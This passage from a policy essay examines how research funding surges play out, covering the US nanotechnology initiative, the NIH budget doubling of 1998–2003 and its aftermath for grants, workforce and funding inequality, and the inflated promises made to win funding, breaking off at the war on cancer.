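Jung and Lee (2014), in *The impacts of science and technology policy interventions on university research*, looked for changes in the research itself, using a difference-in-differences analysis of US nanotechnology patents filed between 1996 and 2007. They compared American universities with other research institutions in the United States and abroad, before and after the initiative began. Relative to those institutions, the universities drew more on knowledge from industry, branched out less into novel technologies, narrowed the scope of their research and became less likely to produce technological breakthroughs. Jung and Lee conclude that a targeted program may make university research more efficient but could also make breakthroughs less likely.

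If the initiative had only renamed a fixed set of projects, the character of the universities' patents should not have shifted in this way. The study is therefore evidence of a real response, though an unwelcome one for a government hoping for breakthroughs. But relabeling could also produce part of the result. If universities began to present more of their ordinary materials research as nanotechnology after 2000, the added patents would make their nanotechnology patents look narrower and less original on average, even if no inventor's work had changed. Following the same inventors across the whole period would help to rule this out. Some of the other American institutions in the comparison group may also have received money from the initiative, in which case the study would understate its effects.

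### What a shared label can do

Relabeling does the most damage when a funder wants work that would not otherwise exist. The platinum chemist would probably have found money elsewhere for much of her research, so her grant adds little new work, and counting it makes the field look larger than it is. Relabeling does less damage when the funder mainly wants to bring together people who already work on related problems. A physicist and a biologist who study objects of the same size may need the same instruments without knowing it, and a common name can help them find each other.

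The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), an early review of the initiative, argued that nanoscale work required a new kind of training, for students who knew one discipline deeply and were willing to cross into others. The hope that the specialties would develop a common language has some support. In 2012 a chemistry terminology project, described in *Impact of Nanotechnology on Chemistry*, analyzed keywords, citations and nano-prefixed terms. It concluded that the terms were spread across many fields but had matured enough for chemists to start agreeing on common definitions. This is evidence that scientists came to share a vocabulary, but weaker evidence that they worked together more or that the initiative caused the change.

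Shared equipment is more tangible. In FY2024 the agencies classified $250.9 million, about 11% of the total, as spending on research infrastructure and instruments, and nearly two-thirds of it came from the Department of Energy. Much of this money supports facilities open to outside scientists, some with equipment that few universities could afford alone. A project that has changed only in name can still lead to new work if the name brings a chemist to one of these facilities and she learns a new technique there. In 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended that Congress reauthorize the program as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and direct the agencies to renew and expand those facilities.

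## Hiring, building and the shortage that followed: the NIH doubling of 1998–2003

Because the doubling raised the whole NIH budget, biomedical scientists could benefit without relabeling their work, and the field responded mainly by growing. Universities built laboratories and filled them with people whose salaries depended on grants, but much of this new capacity was ready only when the budget had almost stopped rising.

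### Five years of fast growth

In 1998 a bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five, according to Freeman and Van Reenen. The federal government was running surpluses, and universities, scientific societies and disease advocacy groups all supported the increase. Sampat (2023) recalls in *Doubling Down* that advocates placed poll-tested messages in opinion pieces across the country.

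The NIH budget grew by 14% to 15% a year and reached $27.1 billion in FY2003 (Smith, 2006, *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)*, Congressional Research Service). Salaries, equipment and supplies for biomedical research also became more expensive, so purchasing power grew by only about 66%. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that the NIH's budget was about half as large as all other federal research spending combined before the doubling, and 92% as large by 2003. It also cites evidence that biomedical scientists had not foreseen an increase of this size and speed.

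The NIH has to commit each year's appropriation before the year ends, so its staff were under pressure to spend quickly, and they made more and larger awards. The agency's standard project grant, the R01, gives a scientist enough money to run an independent laboratory. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new R01s awarded each year rose by 30%, and their average value rose by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000.

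The NIH also increased its number of targeted calls, known as requests for applications, from 99 in FY1996 to 236 in FY2003 (NIH, 2006). Applications to these calls more than doubled between 1998 and 2003, while other applications grew by 36%. But the calls' share of the money for project grants rose only from about 12% to 16%. Scientists with new proposals also had nearly the same chance of success whether or not they were answering a call.

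### Why each university expanded

Universities needed laboratory space to compete for the new money. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected that research institutions would commit $15 billion to new facilities between 1998 and 2007, compared with $3.2 billion between 1990 and 1997. That is about $1.5 billion a year, up from $0.4 billion, before adjusting for inflation. Institutions paid for the expansion with donations, state and local funds, and loans.

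Overhead payments made it easier to justify borrowing. According to Smith, an average NIH project grant cost about $400,000 a year, of which 28%, or about $112,000, was overhead. Suppose a university borrows $20 million at 5% over thirty years for a building with room for 20 laboratories, and repays about $1.3 million a year. If every laboratory holds one average grant, the overhead comes to $2.2 million a year, which covers the loan and helps pay for heating, cleaning and administration. The overhead barely covers the loan if 12 laboratories are funded, and falls short if only ten are. The university owes the same amount every year for the full thirty years, whatever happens to the NIH budget.

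During the doubling, an administrator could reasonably expect to fill such a building. In 2001, 37% of the scientists who applied for NIH project grants won at least one, and grants lasted about four years on average. Grants also paid overhead and much of the salaries of the people inside. Michael Lauer, the former head of the NIH's outside grants, criticizes this incentive to expand.

Each university had little reason to consider how its expansion would affect other applicants' chances of winning grants. In 1998, 19,744 scientists applied for project grants and 6,994 of them, or 35%, won at least one. A university that added 20 applicants would have increased the pool by only 0.1%. If 200 universities had each added 20, the pool would have grown by a fifth, and with the same number of winners the chance of winning would have fallen to 29%. A university that didn't expand would have faced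 the same lower odds, without the extra grants that more applicants could bring.

Lauer recalls in the Statecraft interview that President Eisenhower's advisers worried about this danger decades earlier. They thought paying faculty salaries from federal grants would create a soft money system, but they recommended the payments anyway and proposed no remedy. Officials also encouraged the expansion of the late 1990s. Elias Zerhouni, who directed the NIH from 2002, pointed out that universities had responded to calls from successive administrations and Congress for more research on emerging health problems.

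### Postdocs first, permanent posts later

In a biomedical laboratory, postdocs and graduate students do most of the hands-on work under a senior scientist, called the principal investigator. A laboratory with a new grant can hire a postdoc quickly, and the university doesn't have to promise a job after the grant ends. A new faculty post takes longer to create and is harder to abolish. Freeman and Van Reenen found that the number of postdocs in American biomedical laboratories rose rapidly during the doubling, while the number of principal investigators barely changed.

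Their other figures show a smaller gap. Full-time senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13% during the doubling, and postdocs in the biological sciences by 18%. The doubling also added people to a career path that already had too few permanent posts. The life sciences had 54 postdocs for every 100 tenured faculty members in 1987 and 77 in 1999, when the doubling had just begun. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20% to 30% could expect to do so in the 2000s.

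Much of the increase in postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born postdocs had earned their doctorates outside the United States. This helped laboratories grow faster than American universities could train people, without drawing all their recruits from other American fields. It also meant that many of the newcomers had moved to the United States for jobs that depended on the NIH budget.

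Universities also admitted more doctoral students. Hur and colleagues report that admissions in the biomedical sciences rose by 23% in five years. A student who enrolled in 2002 and took six years to finish would have looked for a postdoc position in 2008, after the NIH's purchasing power had been falling for several years. Hur and colleagues cite earlier research showing that interest in doctoral programs depends on the job market when students enroll, rather than the one they can expect when they graduate. That market can look healthy when recent graduates are employed in temporary posts.

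Hur and colleagues also used a national survey of people with doctorates to compare biomedical postdocs in 1995 with those in 2001 and 2003. Postdocs stayed longer in their positions after funding increased. The change was clearest among US citizens, who, unlike visa holders, face no legal limit on how long they can stay. This fits the idea that a postdoc position is partly a place to wait for a permanent job, and that grant money lets more people wait longer.

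### How a level budget reduces new awards

The NIH budget grew by about 15% in FY2003, 3% in FY2004 and 2.2% in FY2005. In FY2006 the appropriation fell slightly, for the first time since 1970. Research prices kept rising, and Smith calculated that the president's request for FY2007 would buy 8.7% less than the FY2003 budget had. Others had put the loss at nearly 11%, using a price index that the government later corrected.

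These changes were small compared with the doubling, but they had a large effect on the money available for new grants. *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz, 2012) used simple year-by-year models and found that modest changes in a research budget can dramatically affect the people who depend on it. This happens because much of the budget is already committed to existing grants, so new awards absorb nearly all of any change. Larson called the growth "euphoria" and the shortage that followed "hangover".

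The hypothetical agency again begins with $100 million a year and starts 25 four-year grants a year, each costing $1 million a year. This time its budget grows by 15% a year for five years and then stays level, much as the NIH's did, instead of doubling at once. Each year the agency can replace the grants that have just expired and start one more for every $1 million added to its budget that year.

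In the first year of growth, 25 grants expire and the budget rises by $15 million, so the agency starts 40 new grants. In each of the next three years, another 25 grants from before the surge expire and the budget rises by a little more than the year before, so the agency starts 42, then 45, then 48. In the fifth year, the 40 grants from the first year expire and the budget rises by $26 million, so the agency starts 66. In the sixth year, the budget stays flat and only the 42 grants from the second year expire, so the agency can start only 42. That is 36% fewer than the year before, even though the budget is still twice as large as it was before the surge.

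If applicants submit 220 proposals in the fifth year, 30% succeed. If they submit the same number in the sixth year, 19% succeed. If they submit 18% more that year, matching the rise at the NIH between 2003 and 2004, 16% succeed.

The table compares this example with what happened at the NIH. The budgets come from Smith, and the counts of applications and awards for research project grants come from NIH (2006).

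| Fiscal year | NIH budget | Applications | Awards | Success rate | New awards in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $13.7 billion | 24,151 | 7,518 | 31.1% | 25 |
| 1999 | $15.6 billion | 26,408 | 8,556 | 32.4% | 40 |
| 2000 | $17.8 billion | 27,798 | 8,765 | 31.5% | 42 |
| 2001 | $20.5 billion | 28,368 | 9,098 | 32.1% | 45 |
| 2002 | $23.5 billion | 30,068 | 9,396 | 31.2% | 48 |
| 2003 | $27.1 billion | 34,710 | 10,393 | 29.9% | 66 |
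| 2004 | $27.9 billion | 40,861 | 10,052 | 24.6% | 42 |
| 2005 | $28.6 billion | 43,069 | 9,599 | 22.3% | 45 |

The number of NIH awards followed the same pattern during the doubling, with smaller swings. It rose by 14% in 1999, by 2% to 4% in each of the next three years, and by 11% in 2003. Part of the new money went to larger grants, so the number of awards rose less than the budget. The fall after 2003 was milder than in the example because the budget was still growing a little and real grants do not all last four years. By 2005 the NIH was making 8% fewer awards than at the peak. New R01s fell further, by 20% between 2003 and 2006.

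The decline in awards therefore explains only part of the fall in the success rate. Alone, it would have lowered the rate from 29.9% in 2003 to 27.7% in 2005, while the growth in applications alone would have lowered it to 24.1%. Together they brought it to 22.3%, and Smith estimated a rate of 19% for 2006.

If the budget in the example stays level for longer, the sequence of 42, 45, 48 and 66 repeats every four years, so new awards recover once the big cohort expires. Zerhouni expected some relief of this kind as the grants from 2003 to 2005 ended. New R01 awards rose by about 10% in 2007, though Freeman and Van Reenen note that the NIH had also cut the budgets of existing projects to fund more of them. The larger recovery did not come, and the success rate stayed close to 20% from 2005 to 2018. Cuts and inflation reduced the agency's capacity to support research by 22% in the years after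 the doubling, according to *NIH Appropriations & Grant Trends* from FASEB, a federation of biological research societies that lobbies for a larger NIH budget.

Congress gave the NIH another temporary increase in the 2009 economic stimulus law, which the agency had to commit within two years. Short increases cause a similar problem. Suppose the agency in the example has a steady budget of $200 million, which pays for 50 new four-year grants each year, and receives an extra $20 million a year for two years. If it starts 20 additional four-year grants at once, it still has to pay for them in the third and fourth years, after the extra money ends. It can therefore make 70 new awards in the first year, 50 in the second, 30 in the third and 50 in the fourth. The agency can avoid this drop by limiting the additional grants to two years, but the laboratories that won them will then all need new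 money at the same time.

Larson and colleagues also modeled a sudden cut, based on sequestration, the automatic reductions in federal spending due in January 2013. The same mechanism applies, because an agency that honors its existing grants has to take nearly all of a cut out of new ones.

### The applicants who came late

Applications to the NIH rose by about 5,900 between 1998 and 2002, then by 13,000 over the next three years, as the doubling ended. In her letter *Response to: "Rescuing the NIH before it is too late"*, Ruiz Bravo (2006), who headed the agency's outside grants, attributed the late rise largely to new capacity at institutions that had benefited from the doubling. Universities take years to plan and construct a building and recruit scientists to work in it, and a postdoc hired in 1999 might not apply for a first grant until several years later. Universities had based these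 decisions on a budget that was growing by 15% a year.

Most of the growth in applications came from more people applying. The number of scientists applying for project grants rose by 61% between 1998 and 2005, from 19,744 to 31,791, while the average number of applications per person rose by 11%. The NIH expected more than 46,000 applications in 2006 and more than 49,000 in 2007, about twice as many as in 1998.

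Freeman and Van Reenen put more emphasis on repeat submissions. In 1997, 55% of new R01 winners had succeeded with the first version of their proposal, but only 28% had in 2007. The others had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project by about a year. Because the NIH counts repeat submissions within a year only once, its figures leave out some of the extra writing and reviewing, but resubmissions could not have produced most of the growth in applicants.

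Many of the additional applicants stayed. FASEB found that 116% more scientists applied for project grants in 2018 than in 1998, while applications per person had risen by only 5%. Compared with 2003, the NIH received 40% more applications for R01s and similar grants in 2018 but made only 1% more awards, even though it had added six grant types to the category that year. The five-year surge had helped to leave more scientists competing for about the same number of grants fifteen years after it ended.

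### Who paid for the adjustment

Most people who work on federally funded research projects are students or postdocs, according to AAU, an association of research universities. Faculty are a small share of the workforce on NIH grants, and other staff often make up about 40%. When a laboratory has less money, its head can save most by employing fewer students, postdocs and other staff.

The slowdown affected people at every level. At the NIH's own laboratories, the number of principal investigators fell by 9%. Scientists who had won their first grants during the doubling had to renew them against many more competitors. The success rate for first-time R01 applicants fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006. Postdocs trained during the growth years were looking for independent posts when universities had less reason to create them. Freeman and Van Reenen concluded that much of the harm fell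 on young researchers.

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence on what happens to people when the money stops. It studies R01 grants that came up for renewal between 2005 and 2018 and that the NIH renewed. For more than a fifth of these, the new money arrived more than 30 days late. Tham and colleagues linked university payroll records to tax and earnings data, which let them follow everyone the grants had paid. They compared people in laboratories with a funding gap to people in similar laboratories without one, before and after the old grant expired.

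In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap raised the probability that a person was no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points among graduate students and postdocs, and there was no effect on faculty. Using the 2020 census, Tham and colleagues estimated that about half of the people the gaps pushed out of US employment had left the country. Almost nine in ten published less often than before. People who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their counterparts in laboratories without a gap.

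When one grant lapsed at a laboratory with several R01s, the head could keep paying people from another, and the estimated effects on their employment and earnings were close to zero. This supports the view that the gaps caused the departures, because a general problem like a weak job market would probably have affected both groups. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Staff can't know how long a gap will last, so some leave as soon as the money becomes uncertain. One scientist told Tham and colleagues that a technician had already taken another job by the time the laboratory's grant came through.

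These gaps occurred in years of budget growth as well as decline, and administrative delays can cause them, so the study does not measure the effect of the doubling. But it probably understates what people lose in a contraction, since every laboratory in it eventually regained its funding. It also suggests how falling success rates could have harmed the laboratories that survived. If a scientist has to submit a renewal two or three times, the old grant is more likely to run out before the new one begins.

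The departures are also a reason to doubt that a funder can make up for a pause by paying more later. A laboratory can resume spending within months of receiving a new grant, but it can't easily bring back a trained postdoc who has moved abroad and stopped publishing.

### Whether the doubling bought more science

Freeman and Van Reenen reported that most biomedical scientists believed the doubling had greatly increased the rate of discovery, but found little clear evidence that it had. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories continued to rise steadily after 1999 but did not visibly accelerate. Between 1995 and 2005, biology and medicine received a growing share of federal money for basic research, but their share of American scientific papers did not increase. Freeman and Van Reenen concluded in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account for general readers in *Issues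 in Science and Technology*, that the doubling did not appear to have produced a dramatic increase in high-quality research.

These comparisons end too early to settle the question. A grant awarded in 2003 might produce its main papers between 2005 and 2008, and some of the buildings that universities started during the doubling were not finished by 2005. Paper counts also give a minor paper the same weight as a major discovery. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledged this problem, and also that there was no good estimate of what would have happened without the doubling. They could not rule out that the money had produced more and better science. They argued more firmly that the same money would probably have produced more if it had been spread more evenly over time.

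They also cited a study by Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. This is relevant to a surge because an agency with more money can fund proposals that would otherwise have fallen just below the cut-off. But a scientist who narrowly misses one grant may find money elsewhere, so the comparison measures the value of that particular grant and could miss the effect of increasing the total money available.

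Hur and colleagues found no significant overall change in the number of papers that postdocs published or presented at conferences after funding increased. Foreign postdocs with permanent residence produced more of both without spending significantly longer in their positions, while US citizens stayed longer and published about as much as before. The survey counted papers from the previous five years, so even the 2003 answers included work from the start of the doubling. Because they measured time since a US doctorate, their results may not apply well to postdocs trained abroad, who made up a large part of the increase in postdoc numbers. If there were more postdocs and each published as much as before, total output would still have grown.

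Some of the money may have raised the cost of research rather than the amount done. When funding grows faster than the supply of qualified scientists can, laboratories compete for the same people and pay them more. Freeman and Van Reenen raised this possibility, but thought recruitment from abroad had made it less likely than in earlier surges. The average NIH project grant still grew by 23% after inflation. Ruiz Bravo attributed the growth of R01s to the complexity of modern research and its rising cost. A larger grant can pay for better experiments, which would not show up in a count of papers, or for the same experiments at higher prices.

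Zerhouni defended the expansion in 2006, saying that universities' investment was creating entirely new fields of research and speeding up progress across biomedicine, as the country had wanted. If he was right, the share of papers in biology and medicine would be a poor test, because a new field publishes little at first. But he did not measure how many new fields would not have started without the doubling. He also pointed to the 63% fall in deaths from heart disease over about thirty years, during which the NIH had spent roughly $4 per American per year on cardiovascular research. This supports steady funding over decades, and most of the decline came before the doubling could have affected patients.

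In 2023, Sampat judged the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best." He acknowledged that it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise, but his instinct was that the larger pool of competitors, the low success rates and the flaws that the doubling had left in the grant system were bad for innovative research. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested that this may be because scientists who have to submit proposal after proposal avoid large, uncertain questions and choose manageable ones that reviewers already favor. If so, the doubling could have increased the number of papers but reduced the number of unusual ones, and the available counts would not show the drop.

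## Which investigators and universities got the money

Most of the extra grants of the doubling years went to scientists who had held NIH grants before. Between 1998 and 2003, the NIH increased the number of R01s and equivalent awards it made each year by 1,123, according to figures in Freeman and Van Reenen, and 948 of the additional awards went to previously funded applicants. Those applicants had won about three-quarters of the awards before the budget rose, so the additional awards were distributed in much the same way as earlier ones.

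### Why established laboratories have a head start

Reviewers want evidence that a proposed experiment will work, usually preliminary data from a small version of the study that the applicant has already run. A laboratory with a current grant can produce these data with its existing staff and equipment, but a newcomer has to find the money elsewhere. If a surge starts suddenly, the established laboratory can apply in the next round, while the newcomer may need another year or two.

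Applications also take a lot of paperwork. Lauer says in the Statecraft interview that a typical NIH application runs to 100 to 150 pages, of which the research plan takes up about 12. Most of the rest describes budgets, facilities, staff and safeguards for human subjects and animals. A university with hundreds of grants employs people who have filled in these pages many times, and it may also have spare space where a new project can start at once.

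The pressure to spend each year's appropriation on time also helps established applicants, because the quickest ways to spend a large increase are to enlarge existing awards and fund proposals that reviewers have already scored. In R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others*, the economist Donna Ginther says that grants grew during the doubling because experienced investigators do better in NIH review. Some money also comes as center grants, which pay for several projects and shared instruments under one director. The large genome centers are a well-known example. Few universities have enough scientists working on one subject to apply for these grants.

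*The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* points out that advantages in winning grants and in grant size multiply. A scientist whose applications succeed 1.5 times as often as a rival's, and whose awards are 1.5 times as large, collects 2.25 times as much money per application. Some of that money then pays for the preliminary data in the next application.

### First-time and experienced applicants

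Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for R01s and equivalent grants separate scientists who had never won one from those who had.

| Fiscal year | First-time applications | Awards | Success rate | Previously funded applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8,515 | 1,903 | 22.3% | 7,404 | 3,240 | 43.8% |
| 1998 | 6,817 | 1,545 | 22.7% | 13,666 | 4,782 | 35.0% |
| 2003 | 8,377 | 1,720 | 20.5% | 16,325 | 5,730 | 35.1% |
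| 2006 | 9,399 | 1,384 | 14.7% | 19,822 | 4,677 | 23.6% |

Their main table gives 21.3% for first-time applicants in 1998, but that is the rate for 1997. The appendix has the correct figure.

After the doubling ended, success rates fell by a similar proportion for both groups, dropping 28% among first-time applicants and 33% among previously funded applicants between 2003 and 2006. Previously funded applicants were about 1.5 times as likely to succeed as first-time applicants in 1998 and 1.6 times as likely in 2006, but they had been almost twice as likely in 1980, so the gap was long-standing. First-time applicants did lose a little ground during the growth years, because their applications rose by 23% and their awards by only 11%, while both rose by about 20% for previously funded applicants.

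The gap also overstates how much reviewers favor established names. Many experienced applicants were asking to continue a project the NIH already supported, and in 2003 such requests succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 24% for new projects. Experienced applicants have passed the same kind of review at least once, so they would probably do better on average even if reviewers couldn't see who they were.

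Scientists were getting their first grants at older and older ages well before the doubling. The average age of a new R01 recipient was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute most of the rise to the way laboratories came to be organized, with older investigators winning the grants and employing younger scientists as postdocs. They don't blame the doubling, though they note that the NIH did not use the extra money to improve young scientists' prospects. Lauer adds that mandatory retirement ended in the early 1990s, so professors who brought in grants could keep doing so after 65. The average age at a first independent award is 45 according to the interview, but the agency's own figure for FY2025 is 42 (NIH, 2026).

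### How unequal the grants became

In *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding*, two NIH officials, Lauer and Roychowdhury (2021), applied measures of income inequality to investigators' grant funding. The simplest is the share that goes to the top 1%. Another, the Theil index, covers all investigators but is most sensitive to differences at the top. It is the average of r × ln(r) over all investigators, where r is an investigator's funding divided by the mean.

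Suppose four investigators share $1.6 million, and one has $1 million while the others have $200,000 each. The average is $400,000, so the leader has 2.5 times the average and the others have 0.5 times the average. The leader contributes 2.5 × ln 2.5, or 2.29, and each of the others contributes 0.5 × ln 0.5, or −0.35. The four numbers add up to 1.25, and dividing by four gives an index of 0.31. If all four had the same amount, the index would be zero.

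Suppose a surge doubles the total to $3.2 million. If everyone's funding doubles, the index stays at 0.31, because it depends only on each recipient's share. It falls to 0.08 if the four split the new money equally and rises to 0.70 if the leader gets all of it. A surge can therefore make funding more or less equal, depending on who receives the new money.

During the doubling, the top 1% of investigators and the bottom half both increased their share of project grant money, while the share of those in between shrank. One would expect this if an agency made more awards and larger ones at the same time. The top 1% received 8% of the money in 1998 and close to 10% in recent years. By 2020 the difference was worth about $420 million a year to some 300 people, enough for 800 average grants.

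It is harder to say how much of the change the doubling caused. Lauer and Roychowdhury date the worsening to the doubling in their abstract, but in their results inequality rises from the early 1990s until 2006. After a plateau, it climbed again from 2013, the year of the automatic budget cuts, until 2017. Research Professional News' *Top researchers—often old, white and male—gain most from budget shifts* reports the NIH's finding that funding concentrates when the budget changes rapidly, which would include cuts. That makes sense if scientists with several grants are quicker to apply in good years and more likely to stay funded in bad ones.

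From 2018 to 2020, funding inequality fell almost to its 2013 level, although the NIH budget was growing substantially. Lauer told Times Higher Education that he didn't know why, but that the agency's decision to fund more early-career scientists might explain it.

The share of funded investigators with three or more project grants rose from 4.3% in FY1995 to 11.3% in FY2020, according to Lauer and Roychowdhury's tables. R&D World gives 10.7% for 2025, so the share has changed little since. Nguyen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Gender, Racial, and Ethnic and Inequities in Receipt of Multiple National Institutes*, found that women and Black investigators were underrepresented in this group even after adjusting for career stage and degree. Still, most of the inequality that Lauer and Roychowdhury measured was within gender and racial groups rather than between them.

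Money is even more concentrated among institutions. In 2020 the NIH gave project grants to 1,097 organizations. The top tenth have been receiving about 70% of the money, and the bottom half well under 5%. This inequality also rose after the doubling, fell in the late 2000s, and has since risen slightly. Funding also varies by state. Between 2004 and 2013 the ten best-funded states received, on average, 19 times as much per resident as the bottom ten, according to *Biases in grant proposal success rates, funding rates and award sizes*.

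A more recent case suggests that growth in funding need not concentrate it further. *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025* reports that this funding more than doubled in real terms over the period, while the ten largest recipients' share moved between 53.5% and 61.3% with no trend. This was one specialty, and its growth took ten years instead of five. The leading departments kept their lead and so still received most of the new money.

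### Whether a fourth grant is worth less than a first

Concentrating grants in a few laboratories wastes money if a large laboratory does less with an additional grant than a smaller one would. Suppose a laboratory's first grant yields five papers a year, its second four, its third three and its fourth two. A laboratory with all four publishes 14 papers and looks like the best in its field, but two such laboratories with two grants each would publish 18 in total. Moving the fourth grant to a scientist who has none adds three papers if that scientist also publishes five with a first grant. If the next applicant would publish only one, the move reduces the total by one.

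The main disagreement is about how good that next applicant is. Studies of funded laboratories alone can't settle it, because they leave out most of the scientists who would benefit from redistribution.

Such studies can measure how output changes with size. The NIH has cited research in which output per dollar tapers off as a laboratory's funding grows. R&D World describes one preprint in which the return to extra money fell markedly once a laboratory had the equivalent of about three R01s, perhaps because large teams are inefficient. A paper that Ginther co-wrote in *Nature Biotechnology* found that teams grew during the doubling, and that as teams grew, their junior scientists became less likely to win funding or tenure and more likely to leave academia. A large laboratory might therefore be a poor place to start a career even if it publishes efficiently.

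Freeman and Van Reenen give a reason to prefer younger applicants even when older ones are equally productive. A project teaches a scientist things that never appear in the published findings, and a 38-year-old has more years to use them than a 62-year-old. Earlier independence would also make research a more attractive career. Francis Collins, then the NIH director, wrote in 2017 that because nobody can predict discoveries, supporting more scientists on a wider range of problems might produce more of the important ones (Reardon, *NIH to limit the amount of grant money a scientist can receive*).

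Some science, however, needs expensive instruments and large teams. In the Statecraft interview, Lauer proposes funding institutions instead of projects. A university that now receives $100 million a year in many small grants might get a single grant of $90 million, decide how to divide it, and have experts review the results later. It could buy equipment that no project grant would cover and give someone six months to try an odd idea. The money would stay concentrated in the same universities, but a scientist there would no longer need a string of previous grants to get a share.

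Holding several grants also protects a laboratory's staff. About two-thirds of the investigators the NIH funded in 2020 had only one project grant, and Ginther describes a small laboratory as "one grant cancellation away from closing". Tham and colleagues similarly found that funding gaps drove people out mainly in laboratories with a single R01. In medical schools, extra grants may simply pay the investigator's own salary. Stanford generally expects some of its research faculty to raise 80% of their salary and benefits from outside sources by the end of their third year.

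The evidence gives a reasonable case against awarding the same person a fourth or fifth grant. It gives much less support for limiting every laboratory to one grant, or for spreading money evenly across universities, since shared equipment is worth more where many people can use it.

### Attempts to spread the money

The NIH has found it easier to help newcomers than to limit funding for the best-funded scientists. Until the agency ended paylines (score cutoffs for funding) in 2025, several of its institutes funded first-time applicants with somewhat weaker review scores than they required from established scientists. In 2006 the NIH cut continuing grants by 2.35% and spent the savings on new researchers. First-time awards rose from 1,384 that year to 1,663 in 2007, almost as many as in 2003. One institute, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, favored scientists with no other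 support over those with more than $500,000 in grants. The first round of this policy kept ten laboratories open, according to Pennisi's *When There's Not Enough Money To Go Around*.

In May 2017 the NIH proposed limiting the grants held by its most heavily funded investigators. Its Grant Support Index would have given an R01 seven points, smaller grants fewer, and large program and center grants more. According to *NIH proposes cap to balance funding distribution* (Washburn, 2017), investigators with more than 21 points, the equivalent of three R01s, would have had to explain in any new application how they would get back under the limit. The American Thoracic Society's *NIH Scraps Controversial Grant Cap* (2017) reported that the plan would have redirected $250 million to early- and mid-career scientists.

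The NIH withdrew its plan to cap grants per person after five weeks. Senior scientists had protested, including members of the agency's own advisory board, according to APLU's *NIH Abandons Plan to Limit Per-Person Grant Awards*. Ksiazkiewicz reported for the innovation policy group SSTI that Collins said the cap might discourage team science, complex trials and research networks. This was a real weakness of the points system, because money that paid for other people's research would have counted against the director of a center.

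In its place, the NIH announced $1.1 billion over five years for nearly 2,400 grants to early- and mid-career scientists whose proposals had scored well but narrowly missed funding. Between 2017 and 2020, the mix of early-, mid- and late-career investigators stopped shifting toward older scientists, and funding inequality fell. The program may have contributed, but the budget was also rising, and there was no comparison group. In FY2026, the NIH funded a record 1,648 early-stage investigators, 25% above the ten-year average. AAMC found that the total number of project grants fell that year, so early-stage investigators probably received a larger share.

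Since November 2025 the NIH has also told its institutes to consider how much money an applicant already has, according to The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026). In 2026 it revived the idea of a cap, this time counting grants instead of points. It estimated that it could support 1,900 more people with a limit of four grants per investigator, 3,020 more with a limit of three, and 5,230 more with a limit of two. Ginther expects investigators to respond by moving toward center grants. Lauer, whose office designed the 2017 version, told *Science* that spreading the wealth makes sense but that a cap does not address the root problems. Under one version of the plan, a university could comply by asking the NIH to move a grant to another of its own researchers, which would leave the university's share of the money the same.

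## Promises made to win funding, and the cost of missing them

Before scientists can compete for a surge's grants, advocates have to persuade a government to fund it. They usually do this by describing what the money will achieve, and they have reasons to exaggerate.

### Why promises grow

Reviewers of an ordinary grant proposal work in or near the applicant's field, so they know roughly what a laboratory can do in four years and can mark down a proposal that promises too much. People proposing a new program have to win over legislators and budget officials, who are choosing between subjects they don't know well. Thomas Insel, then head of the National Institute of Mental Health, said in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* that members of Congress always ask him what the new idea is and don't want to pay for more of the same. That makes it hard to win funding with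 an accurate forecast of steady progress.

Suppose two groups each ask a ministry for €1 billion. Each would build research tools that the ministry values at €2 billion, and neither is likely to produce a cure within ten years. One group admits this, while the other promises a cure, which the ministry would value at €50 billion. An official who can't judge the science and gives the promise a one-in-ten chance of coming true will value the second proposal €5 billion higher. The honest group loses the funding, which gives it a reason to promise a cure next time.

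When a promise has a distant deadline, most of the politicians and officials involved will have moved on by the time it passes, and the money will have gone to hundreds of laboratories that never made the promise. Any damage to the field's reputation falls on all its scientists, including those who objected. Each advocate therefore gets much of the benefit of exaggerating and suffers little of the harm.

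Christoph Ebell, who became executive director of the European Human Brain Project after its first crisis, described to Scientific American how such promises grow. Someone in a meeting asks for a more exciting draft, the writers promise more, and then everyone, even the scientists, repeats the bigger promises. He called this "a feedback loop" and thought the size of the budget made it stronger.

### The war on cancer

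In December 1969 Mary Lasker, a wealthy campaigner for medical research, bought full-page newspaper advertisements that read "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer," according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. In his January 1971 State of the Union address, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million for "an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer". He compared the effort with splitting the atom and landing on the Moon, according to the profile *President Richard Nixon*, and signed the National Cancer Act that December. The most optimistic supporters promised a cure by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*.

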